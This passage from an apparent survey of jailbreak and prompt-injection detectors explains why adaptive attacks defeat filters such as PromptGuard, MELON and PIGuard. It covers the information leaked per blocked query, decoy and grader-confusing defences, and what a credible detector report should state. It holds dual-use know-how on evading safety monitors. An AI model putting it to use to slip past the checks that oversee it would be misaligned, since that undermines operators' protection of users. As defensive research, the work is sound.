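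Keeping less data also protects users. TwinGate stores only embeddings and past decisions. An embedding reveals less than the text of a query, but it still records roughly what someone asked about. Chen and colleagues likewise preferred embeddings to full images, partly for privacy. Brown and colleagues' monitor has to keep excerpts of suspicious conversations because the reviewing model reads them.

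Comparing users with one another has a further drawback. The web-search cache that matched the two weather questions compares queries only within a session, to keep users' data separate. A monitor for attacks that use many accounts has to compare queries across accounts, so it can refuse an honest person's request because of a stranger's earlier queries. That person cannot see those queries and has little basis for an appeal. For customers with zero data retention, the provider has no history to search, so these customers have to run the monitor on their own systems.

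## Testing a detector against attackers who adapt

Most detection rates reported so far come from attacks not adapted to the detector. A real attacker who gets blocked will reword the text and try again, so a defender also has to test the detector against people and programs trying to defeat it.

Testers use three methods. A replay test runs the detector on a fixed list of old attacks, as the 2026 audit of 100 jailbreaks did. A general search test uses a standard attack such as PAIR to find prompts that work on the unprotected target model, then counts how many of them the detector flags. An adaptive test includes the detector in the search, so a prompt succeeds only if the target model complies with it and the detector does not flag it.

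Suppose an attacker can choose among three styles of rewording. The last column assumes that, within each style, flags and compliance are independent.

| Style | Target model complies | Detector flags it | Complies without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 5% | 28.5% |

A search that optimizes only for compliance will select style A, and the tester will report a detection rate of 95%. An adaptive search will select style B, which has a detection rate of 50% and succeeds in 30% of attempts. With 20 independent attempts per goal, an attacker would achieve 60% of goals using style A and 99.9% using style B.

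Only the adaptive test measures security, because the attacker chooses which attacks the detector faces. A replay test can be even more misleading than a general search test, because the old attacks may have been in the detector's training data and many no longer work on current models.

An adaptive test also assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works. Cryptographers have made the same assumption about ciphers since Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it for military use in 1883. It is reasonable for detectors because companies publish their methods, employees who know them change jobs, and attackers can learn a good deal from which prompts get blocked. Replacing a detector after its workings leak also takes much longer than changing a leaked password.

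Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped MELON, a detector that looks for instructions hidden in material that an AI assistant reads. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the material. On Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when it was given full details of the method and its code.

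### The October 2025 tests of twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including MELON. For each defence, they picked the attack that seemed most likely to work. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Four of the defences were filters that screen text for attacks. PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are small trained classifiers, and Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The researchers tested them on 80 cases in which an AI assistant reads material containing a hidden instruction. The search could make up to 800 queries per case, and it received the filter's verdict and confidence score each time. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant:

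| Filter | Success of a fixed old attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard looks perfect in a replay test. It was also the most resistant filter in the adaptive test, but it stopped the assistant from completing nearly half of the harmless tasks that the assistant could do without it. The researchers did not set the filters to a common false-positive rate, so the table doesn't show which filter would be best at an acceptable rate.

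The choice of test affects the results even without a filter. The old attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to trick AI assistants, some of which had defences. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

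The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a filter's value. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The people behind the two groups of submissions probably differed in skill or persistence, since the filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier.

As with PAIR, these success rates may overstate what paraphrasing alone can do, because the attackers didn't have to preserve a text's meaning. But many of the successful texts read like routine office notes, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter could not catch them without a large increase in false alarms. Fluent paraphrases are hard to filter for the same reason. Attackers who adapted also got past the query-grouping monitor that had stopped most PAIR attacks.

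*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks when testing TS-Guard, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 5.3% of the time and adaptive ones 54.6%. The adaptive benchmark was harder in other ways too, since the attacker could alter the user's messages and had five attempts instead of one. With no guard, the rates were 32.7% and 95.0%.

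An adaptive search doesn't always find the best attack. Shi and colleagues ran three attacks against eight defences for Gemini, first preparing the attacks on the unprotected model and then searching with each defence in place. The adaptive version did worse in eight of the 24 combinations. As with the perplexity filter, the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the risk, so a tester should run both versions.

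### What an attacker learns from an alarm

Every visible block gives the attacker some information. Observing an event with probability p provides −log₂ p bits. If an attacker expects the detector to block 99% of attempts, another block provides only about 0.01 bits, while an attempt that gets through provides 6.6 bits. The average is about 0.08 bits per query. If the detector blocks half of the attempts, the average is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no verdict can provide.

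Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied how the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the information in each reply. Their formula says that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the number of useful bits per query. With ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000 queries at 0.01 bits each and 100 queries at 0.1 bits.

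The formula can't be exact for a yes-or-no question. A reply that fully reveals the answer provides 1 bit, so one query is enough, but the formula gives about 10. It works better as a rule of thumb for weak signals, where halving the information in each reply roughly doubles the number of queries needed.

Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models and found that attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about 1,000 queries. Access to token probabilities reduced this to about 100, and access to the model's visible reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. The guided attacks, PAIR and GCG, used the extra information efficiently. An attack that kept paraphrasing without using the replies needed far more queries, and extra information didn't help it in the same way. A defender can therefore make a guided search more like blind paraphrasing by removing feedback.

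Explaining a refusal can also help the attacker. In one experiment by Man and colleagues, the attacker could read every message from the program that checked the agent's actions. Attacks succeeded on 30.3% of goals when the program always gave the same refusal, and on 39.3% when it explained each one. The explanations barely helped honest users, raising the share of legitimate tasks completed during attacks from 58.6% to 60.1%.

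The leaked information may not explain the whole increase, because attack success also rose from 1.2% to 2.7% in a separate test where the attacker didn't read the messages. The researchers then had language models revise the program's blocking and explanation rules over several rounds against an attacker that was also improving. With the revised rules, attacks succeeded on 31.1% of goals and the agent completed 68.4% of legitimate tasks, so explanations can be useful if the defender tests what they reveal.

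A defender can also respond to an alarm without refusing the prompt.

| Response | What the attacker learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse immediately | That this attempt failed | A false alarm interrupts an honest user |
| Delay the reply for a human check | That the prompt looked suspicious, if ordinary prompts don't wait | Staff time and slower service |
| Answer, then review and possibly suspend the account | Nothing until the suspension | Any harmful answer has already gone out |
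| Answer normally and only record the alarm | Nothing about the detector | The attack continues, though the defender can study it |

How quickly a service should act on a suspected attack depends on how much harm one answer can do. A service should refuse a disguised request for weapon instructions immediately, even though the refusal gives the attacker feedback. A shop that scores sellers' bottle descriptions can wait. It can give the seller a score, review suspicious listings overnight and move them down the page the next day. If it suspends a seller after 200 versions, the seller can't tell which version was flagged.

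The shop can also give less precise scores. A score from 1 to 10 gives sellers up to 3.3 bits of information, while telling them only whether they reached the top of the page gives at most 1 bit. Less precise scores would also be less useful to honest sellers.

### Defences that interfere with the search

Many automated attacks use a second language model to grade each reply and decide what to try next. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to make those grades misleading. Their system rewords every reply so that the attacker's grader rates it as more harmful, while keeping its meaning the same. The attacker may then stop too soon, believing the attack has worked, or build on an attempt that was not promising.

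A small language model rewords the reply, and another model checks that the original and reworded replies imply each other. If the check fails, the system tries again, up to five times.

The researchers tested D-Judge on GPT-4o with five attacks that unfold over a conversation. They judged success from the original replies, so the rewording could not distort the results. D-Judge cut the average attack success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best of ten other defences, a guard classifier, reduced it only to 40.4%.

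They then varied the strongest of the five attacks:

| Attacker | No defence | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Grader told that replies may be reworded | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Search continues after reaching the highest grade | 73.0% | 30.8% |

Warning the grader made no difference to the success rate with D-Judge. Continuing the search helped the attacker considerably, so part of the protection comes from attacks stopping too soon. In a test with a different grading scale, D-Judge reduced the success rate to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the grader, but only to 34.8% with the newer GPT-5.4. Gong and colleagues did not test an attacker who had redesigned the whole grading process around D-Judge, so their test was only partly adaptive.

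D-Judge also changes the replies that honest users receive. GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a language model, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, though its accuracy at following precise instructions barely changed. Each rewrite takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, and ordinary replies need 1.5 rewrites on average, so a 500-token reply would take about 4 seconds longer. The researchers acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to stop prompts that attackers prepared on another model. It would not help the shop either, because the judge's reply is only a number.

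Another approach is to send the attacker a decoy. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces refusals with answers that look harmful but contain nothing useful. In one of their tests, PAIR's success rate on Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 46% to 4%. Gong and colleagues found a smaller effect in their own tests, where the decoys reduced average success from 58.3% to 42.4%. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses vague, technical-sounding replies to convince attackers that they are making progress. If the model mistakes a harmless question for an attack, these methods give an honest user a misleading answer instead of a refusal.

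The online-learning defence by Kaneko and colleagues also exploits the attacker's search by continuing to train its rewriting model on refused prompts. The table shows how often the PAIR attack succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Target model | No defence | Rewriting model, no further learning | Rewriting model that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 58% | 32% |
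| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 61% | 31% |

The researchers excluded the attack they were testing from the initial training data, so the defence had not been trained on it beforehand. Letting the defence learn during the test further reduced the attack's success on all three models. By the researchers' measure, the defence also didn't reduce the quality of answers to harmless prompts.

All five attacks tested were general-purpose, and they may not have been run live against the protected models. An adaptive test would need an attacker who knows that the defence learns from refusals. It should also check whether someone could corrupt that learning so that the system refuses honest users.

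### What a credible report states

A report on a detector should state what the attacker knew, how many queries they could make and what feedback they received. It should also state whether the paraphrased attacks kept their original meaning, how many the detector caught at a fixed false-positive rate, and how much each successful attack cost. The table gives these details for a hypothetical detector of disguised requests, tested on 100 harmful goals.

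| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The full method, but not the trained weights or exact threshold |
| Query budget | 500 per goal |
| Feedback | The target's answer or a fixed refusal |
| False-positive rate, ordinary prompts | 60 of 50,000 (0.12%) |
| False-positive rate, benign paraphrases of harmless prompts | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) |
| Detection rate, replay test | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
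| Detection rate, general search test | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Detection rate per query, adaptive test | 60% |
| Adaptive attack success, by automated judge | 62 of 100 goals |
| Adaptive attack success, after people checked the meaning and the answers | 50 of 100 goals |
| Queries per success | 628, compared with 165 without the detector |

An attacker with 500 queries achieves about half of the goals against this detector, even though it has a 95% detection rate and a 0.12% false alarm rate. Because the test included only 100 goals, the attacker's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60%.

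An attacker needs only one unflagged prompt that works, so the 60% detection rate per query doesn't show what share of attackers the detector stops. The attacker's success rate per goal is more informative. It depends on the number of queries allowed, so a good report would also give the results after 50 and 200 queries.

Checking the successes by hand makes a large difference, since in 12 of the 62 apparent successes the attacker had changed what the request asked for or the answer contained nothing usable. Automated judges can't be relied on to identify these cases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and points out that they don't all define success in the same way. A report should therefore include the judge's name and the number of its verdicts that people checked.

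To find the average number of queries per success, the tester has to include the queries used on failures. With the detector, the 62 apparent successes took an average of 200 queries each and the other 38 goals used all 500, for a total of 31,400 queries. Dividing by the 50 real successes gives 628 queries per success. Without the detector, the attacker achieved 80 goals with an average of 40 queries each and used all 500 on each of the other 20, for a total of 13,200 queries, or 165 per success.

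A report can still be useful without an adaptive test if it is open about the omission, as Tehabsim and colleagues are.

### What a beatable detector can still do

A detector that attackers can beat may still make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to trace. With PIGuard in place, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71% of cases instead of 100%, and the median number of queries to the first success rose from 13 to 46. The medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the extra queries needed. If every failed search used all 800 queries, the failures alone would add about 327 queries per success. However, PIGuard also blocked many harmless tasks, and a looser threshold would probably slow attackers less.

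The extra queries may cost very little. Shi and colleagues estimated that creating a highly successful attack on an unprotected version of Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10, and the attacker could then reuse the same text in many conversations. Even if a detector quadrupled that cost, spending less than $40 would not deter someone who expected to steal passport numbers.

Losing accounts could be a bigger obstacle. At 628 queries per success and a detection rate of 60%, the hypothetical detector would raise about 377 alarms for each successful attack. If the service suspended accounts after 20 alarms, the attacker would use up about 19 accounts. Failed attempts may also help defenders. In tests of TwinGate, the monitor that links fragments of harmful projects, each failure made related queries easier to recognise. An attacker who searches for working paraphrases on another model avoids most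 of this exposure.

A detector can also take up a lot of skilled attackers' time. Paid attackers, for example, spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newer classifiers.

Extra time helps a defender only if they use it to improve the detector. Man and colleagues revised their program's rules twice after studying attacks. The average success rate of all the attackers they had developed fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first revision and to 32.7% after the second. They measured this on the same tasks they used to write the revisions, so the gains could be smaller on new tasks. Each time they updated the attacker, its success rate against the current rules rose again.
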